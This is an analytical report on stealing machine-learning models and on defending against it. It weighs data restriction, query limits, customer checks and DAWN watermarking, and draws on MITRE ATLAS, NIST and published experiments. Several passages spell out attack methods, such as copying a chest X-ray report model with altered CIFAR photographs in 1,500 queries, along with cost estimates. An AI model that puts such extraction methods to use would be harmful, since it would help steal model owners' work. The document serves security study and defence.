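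There is more reason to protect logs of real user requests, because they usually contain the victim model's answers too. An attacker who steals them doesn't need to query the model, as they would after stealing photographs. No check on prompts or accounts would have caught SenseTime's purchases, since the people who sent the original requests were using Claude for their own purposes. A model's owner can protect its own logs, but not those kept by resellers and other intermediaries, and a rival with millions of users already has plenty of requests from them.

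## Where access to data can be restricted, and at what cost

The owner of a language model can protect its own logs but not a reseller's. Similarly, owners of other models hold only some of the inputs an attacker would want, and competitors, customers and the public hold the rest. Restricting access to the owner's share helps only if the attacker can't extract the model using the rest.

### What an owner controls

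An owner can keep its training set private, stop publishing sample inputs, and say less about the model's classes and how it collected the data. The training set is the most valuable of these to an attacker, but sample inputs are more useful than they look. A product page that shows one picture of each class gives an attacker the one real image per class that Stealix needs. The owner loses almost nothing by taking those pictures down, though this helps only if the attacker can't find others.

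Class names and documentation are harder to restrict because customers need them. Customers have to know what sort of image to send and what an answer such as "class 17" means. The owner could give this information only to paying customers, but an attacker usually has to become a customer anyway.

A model's owner cannot control access to some inputs. Anyone can photograph road signs, and other organisations publish their own datasets. Customers also hold the data they bought the service to analyse, as a hospital that subscribes to a diagnostic service holds scans, so restricting data is mainly a defence against outsiders.

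Private data can also leak. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures to them, describes how an outside researcher got into a private code repository at the facial recognition company Clearview AI through a faulty setting that let anyone register an account. The repository contained keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples.

### What official guidance recommends

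In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE advises organisations to limit the public release of technical information about their AI systems. It gives the same advice about the data, architectures and trained models they use in production, and about any similar ones. MITRE reasons that this can make it harder for an attacker to build an accurate proxy, its term for a substitute model.

This advice seems aimed mainly at attackers who build a proxy from published material without querying the victim. In one case ATLAS describes, OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 language model in 2019, and researchers at Brown University rebuilt it from OpenAI's published description and open-source materials before OpenAI released it. For attackers who train on the victim's answers, ATLAS recommends returning less detailed answers and limiting queries, and does not list withholding data as a countermeasure. None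 of these recommendations cites a study, although some other entries in the catalogue do.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) also does not include withholding data among its suggested measures against model extraction. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST suggests limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones, and designing systems that leak less through side channels such as electromagnetic emissions. It warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round these measures. It cites two practice guides but no experiments that test the measures. It also notes that differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any single training record, gives no guarantee against extraction because it protects the data, not the model.

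An owner must therefore rely on the experiments to estimate how much withholding data would protect a model, and these experiments mostly use data that anyone can download.

### How controlled access works for medical data

Data holders can also share a dataset only with approved people. MIMIC, a family of hospital datasets on the research website PhysioNet, is shared this way. Applicants take a course on research with human subjects and state their institution, and students and postdocs also name a supervisor as a reference. Approval typically takes one to two weeks. Researchers then sign a separate agreement for each dataset they need, and can then use it on a cloud platform or download it.

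The agreement allows users to use the data only for lawful scientific research, and according to PhysioNet, their obligations continue after the agreement ends. Someone who used the data to copy a commercial model for profit would therefore break a contract with PhysioNet, but not one with the model's owner. No technical measure prevents this misuse once the files are on a researcher's own computer.

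The procedure exists to protect patients, so any protection it gives models is a side effect. It probably deters companies that care about their reputation, and it leaves a record of who has the data. It is much weaker against a determined attacker with a university affiliation. MIMIC also includes a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, released under the same terms (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*). Anyone with that collection can train a model on the radiologists' reports and may not need a victim model.

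### How scarce the inputs are in five fields

Fields differ widely in how easily an outsider can get suitable inputs. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the other two columns and the experiments described earlier.

| Field | Where an outsider can get inputs | Coverage by public image generators | Likely benefit of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Almost anywhere | Good | None |
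| Traffic signs | Any road | Probably good | Very small |
| Satellite images | Free from public satellites, or from commercial ones at a price | Partial | Small for common land use, larger for unusual sensors |
| Medical scans | Competitions, research datasets, hospitals | Poor in tests so far | Depends on the disease and type of scan |
| Malware | Sharing services, or the attacker's own work | Not applicable | Small against people who write malware |

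Withholding data is a weaker defence when attackers can get similar data elsewhere, as they can with satellite images. The European Union's Sentinel satellites photograph most of the world's land, and anyone can download the pictures for free. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, the victim's own satellite images gave a much better copy of the model than Stealix's generated ones, so withholding them would be a strong defence if the owner were the only source.

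The people who most want to study a malware detector are malware writers, and the detector's owner cannot stop them from using the malware they wrote. Security companies also pool samples through services such as VirusTotal. MITRE describes an exercise in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a detector of malware traffic from a published design and data similar to their employer's. It performed about as well as the company's own detector, and the researchers then found traffic that evaded detection. As employees, they were well placed to know what similar data looked like, so the exercise is better evidence that such data are useful than that outsiders can easily get them.

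Access to some medical scans is easier to restrict than access to others. Outsiders can already download the retinal scans used in several extraction experiments, which Atli and colleagues trace to a 2015 competition on the website Kaggle. Images of a rare condition that only a few hospitals have photographed would be harder for outsiders to get.

Raj and colleagues copied a gallbladder-cancer classifier using public ultrasound videos released by much the same group of researchers who had built the classifier. This is one of the few cases in which a model's developers could have withheld the attacker's data. They had trained the classifier on only 1,255 ultrasound images from 218 patients. The videos contained 15,800 frames, more than twelve times as many images, though from only 64 videos. The best copy was 77% accurate, compared with 68% and 70% for two radiologists.

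### Copying a radiology model with everyday pictures

Even if an owner could keep every X-ray from an attacker, the attacker might still be able to extract a chest X-ray model using other images. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on CheXagent, a model that writes the findings section of a radiologist's report from an X-ray. The attacker had no medical images and made only 1,500 queries. Zhuang's dissertation later included the same attack.

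The attacker starts with 500 photographs from CIFAR-100 and trains a public model, the substitute, on the victim's reports about them. These reports are repetitive and rarely mention disease, so the attacker prompts a general language model for typical descriptions of healthy and unhealthy chests. The attacker then alters the photographs slightly to make the substitute produce such descriptions, and sends the altered versions to the victim, hoping they will have a similar effect. The substitute trains only on the victim's reports, so errors in the language model's descriptions do not enter the training data directly.

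Shen and colleagues tested the copies on 3,858 real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 590 from a smaller collection, IU X-Ray. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the findings in a generated report, and the relations between them, match those in a radiologist's report.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| Public model before the attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Copy made with unaltered photographs | 12.5 | 14.0 |
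| Copy made with altered photographs | 15.6 | 19.4 |

The copy made with altered photographs reached about three quarters of the victim's score on both collections. The dissertation's scores of 14.1 and 22.3 come from a run with smaller alterations. Another substitute scored higher, at 18.7 and 25.8, but it seems to have kept the victim's image-processing component, which had already been trained on X-rays. It is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker without medical data can do.

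The scores probably make the copies look more useful than they are. Unaltered photographs account for 70% to 80% of the improvement over the public model, even though the reports they produced hardly mentioned disease. A copy can apparently get much of the score by writing a standard report on a healthy chest, but that report wouldn't help a patient with pneumonia. Shen and colleagues also left out CheXbert, a common measure based on the conditions a report mentions, because they consider it unreliable for unusual reports.

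The experiment does not show how much real X-rays would have helped either. Shen and colleagues also started the attack from real X-rays, expecting this to set an upper limit on its success. Instead, the score on MIMIC-CXR was 7.9, compared with 14.1 when they started from everyday photographs and allowed the same size of alteration. They attribute the lower score to the alterations, which distorted images that were already realistic. But an attacker with real X-rays would have no reason to alter them. To decide whether withholding X-rays is worthwhile, an owner would need to know how well a copy made with 1,500 unaltered ones performs, and the paper doesn't report this.

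Although random noise failed as a starting point, the experiment shows that withholding X-rays cannot prevent an attacker from learning a good deal about how such a model writes. Zhuang's abstract reports a method for copying control systems, such as those that manage cooling in data centres, without access to the place where they run. A controller is therefore not guaranteed to be safe even if its inputs occur only inside a company's own buildings.

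### When restriction raises the attacker's costs

An attacker will presumably use the cheapest inputs that give a good enough copy. Let r stand for a way of getting inputs, c_r for what the inputs cost to obtain, n_r for the number of queries they require and p for the price of a query. The attack then costs

min_r (c_r + n_r · p)

If the owner withholds a dataset, the attacker pays for the next cheapest option on this list. The owner's gain is the difference in cost between the two options, which may be very small.

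On CIFAR-10, 45,000 related photographs produced about as good a copy of the model as 5,000 original images. At $0.001 per query, sending the related photographs costs $45 and sending the originals costs $5, so withholding the originals adds only $40. If the owner could withhold the related photographs too, an attacker who trained a generator from scratch with 20 million queries would pay $20,000, far more than the $2,400 that Shafran and colleagues allow for honest labelling. Anyone who only wanted a cheaper product would therefore waste money on the attack.

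If the attacker has a pre-trained generator, sending 45,000 of its pictures also costs $45. Withholding photographs then lowers the accuracy of the attacker's model by about 12 points but adds hardly any expense.

Caps on queries have an even larger effect than prices. Under a cap of 10,000 queries a day, an attacker needs less than a week to send 45,000 queries, but about five and a half years to send 20 million. But an attacker with 100 accounts could send 20 million in 20 days, so a cap's effect depends on how well the owner can recognise linked accounts.

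Restricting access to data is most useful when suitable inputs are rare, nobody else has published a similar set, and no public generator can produce them. If any of these conditions fails, an attacker can easily get suitable inputs elsewhere. The model owner must also charge for queries or limit them, because otherwise an attacker can make up for poor inputs by sending more of them. The owner also needs to know who its customers are, because they already have suitable inputs and restricting data does not change that.

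### Two contrasting cases

A company that sells a traffic-sign classifier meets almost none of these conditions. It could hide its 36,629 training photographs, but an attacker can photograph signs from a car, download another country's benchmark or use an image generator. If the company started from a pre-trained model, Atli and colleagues' 100,000 unrelated photographs would also work, and sending them would cost $100 at $0.001 each. If the classifier runs inside a car, the attacker can query it without limit. Withholding the training photographs might help slightly if the model had been trained from scratch, but the company would do better to spend the money on other defences.

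One hypothetical example is a manufacturer that inspects turbine blades with a scanner of its own design and sells a model that finds cracks in the scans. Only twelve power companies own the scanner. Nobody has published any scans, and public image generators were probably not trained on any. The manufacturer charges for each scan and has a contract with every customer. The manufacturer meets all the conditions, and an outsider would have to use everyday photographs or generated images.

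The experiments with retinas and chest X-rays suggest that such an outsider could still learn something. But a power company would have little use for a crack detector that is wrong much more often than the original. A filter could probably also tell everyday photographs from the scans of a single type of machine as easily as Atli and colleagues' filter told them from retinal scans.

The main threat to the manufacturer is one of its twelve customers. Each has real scans to send, so its queries look ordinary. But a customer that normally sends 200 scans a month would stand out if it sent 5,000, so a monthly limit could help without disrupting normal work. The manufacturer could also forbid customers to publish their scans, because a single well-meaning engineer who posted a few thousand online could undo much of the protection.

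### What restriction costs other people

A ban on publishing scans would protect the manufacturer but harm others. University researchers could not develop a better crack detector, and a power company that doubted the model could not easily get a second opinion. An independent laboratory could test the model only on scans that the manufacturer or a customer supplied, and the manufacturer might choose easy ones.

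This conflict is hard to avoid because auditors and attackers both need real images to measure a model's accuracy. If an owner makes real images so scarce that attackers cannot check their copies, it also becomes hard for outsiders to check the original.

Restricting access to data would make it harder to find errors in earlier work and to study extraction. Had the traffic-sign benchmark been private, Juuti and colleagues could not have spotted the near-duplicates that probably inflated earlier extraction results. Raj and colleagues could measure the risk to a medical classifier only because its developers had released both the model and suitable images.

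Controlled access avoids some of these drawbacks. PhysioNet requires researchers who publish results to share their code, so that others with access to the data can repeat the work. A wait of a week or two is a minor nuisance for a university group, but requiring an institutional affiliation may exclude independent researchers, and the research-only condition excludes companies that want to build products. Where privacy already requires such controls, using them to protect a model adds no further burden. The case for restricting access is much weaker when the data could safely be public, because the restrictions then burden everyone else only to protect the owner's model.

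### Query limits, customer checks and watermarks

Other defences leave the data public and burden customers instead. Query limits are the simplest. MITRE warns that they may not stop attacks that need few queries, and the attack on the radiology model needed only 1,500. Limits work best when the attacker lacks good inputs and has to send millions of queries, so they are more useful alongside restricted data than as a substitute for it.

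Customer checks make it harder to open many accounts, but attackers can buy access through resellers. According to MITRE, these resellers spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to detect and block. Checking every customer properly is possible for a manufacturer with twelve customers but not for a public service with a million.

Altering the answers is less dependable. Raj and colleagues tested three defences of this kind, including Adaptive Misinformation, on a version of the gallbladder classifier. With each defence, at least one of the three attacks produced a better copy than it had without a defence. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 122 images, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Shen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that medical reports must be truthful. A hospital can hardly accept a service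 that deliberately gives some false answers.

Watermarking accepts that copying may succeed and tries to prove it afterwards. In DAWN, the method Szyller and colleagues developed, the service gives false answers to a small share of queries, usually less than 0.5%. A copy trained on the answers learns the false ones too. For each query x, the service uses a secret key to compute a number h(x) between 0 and 2^128, and gives a false answer if

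h(x) < r · 2^128

where r is the share of queries to mark. The same query always gets the same answer, so asking twice does not expose the mark, and an attacker without the key can't predict which answers are false. If the owner later suspects a rival service, a judge can send it the marked queries. An independent model would rarely repeat many of the false answers. Since different customers send different queries, the marks also identify the account that the thief used.

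Szyller and colleagues report that DAWN marked every copy made with two kinds of attack and let the owner prove ownership with a chance of error below 2^−64. It lowered accuracy for customers by 0.03% to 0.5%. That loss matters little for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but if a service that reads medical scans marked 0.5% of queries, it would deliberately give one patient in 200 a wrong answer.

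Good inputs also weaken this defence, because an attacker who has them sends fewer queries and so collects fewer marks. If an innocent model would repeat any given false answer one time in ten, keeping the chance of a false accusation below 2^−64 would require 20 matches, since 0.1^20 is about a fifth of 2^−64. At a marking rate of 0.5%, 45,000 queries contain about 225 marks. But 1,000 original images were enough to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier to 82% accuracy, and 1,000 queries contain only about five marks. Five matches would still be suspicious, but they would be much weaker proof.

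DAWN also depends on the thief offering the copy to the public, because the judge has to be able to query it. It can therefore help identify a rival who sells a stolen classifier online, but not someone who uses the copy privately, for example to grade scans in their own clinic or to search for adversarial examples.
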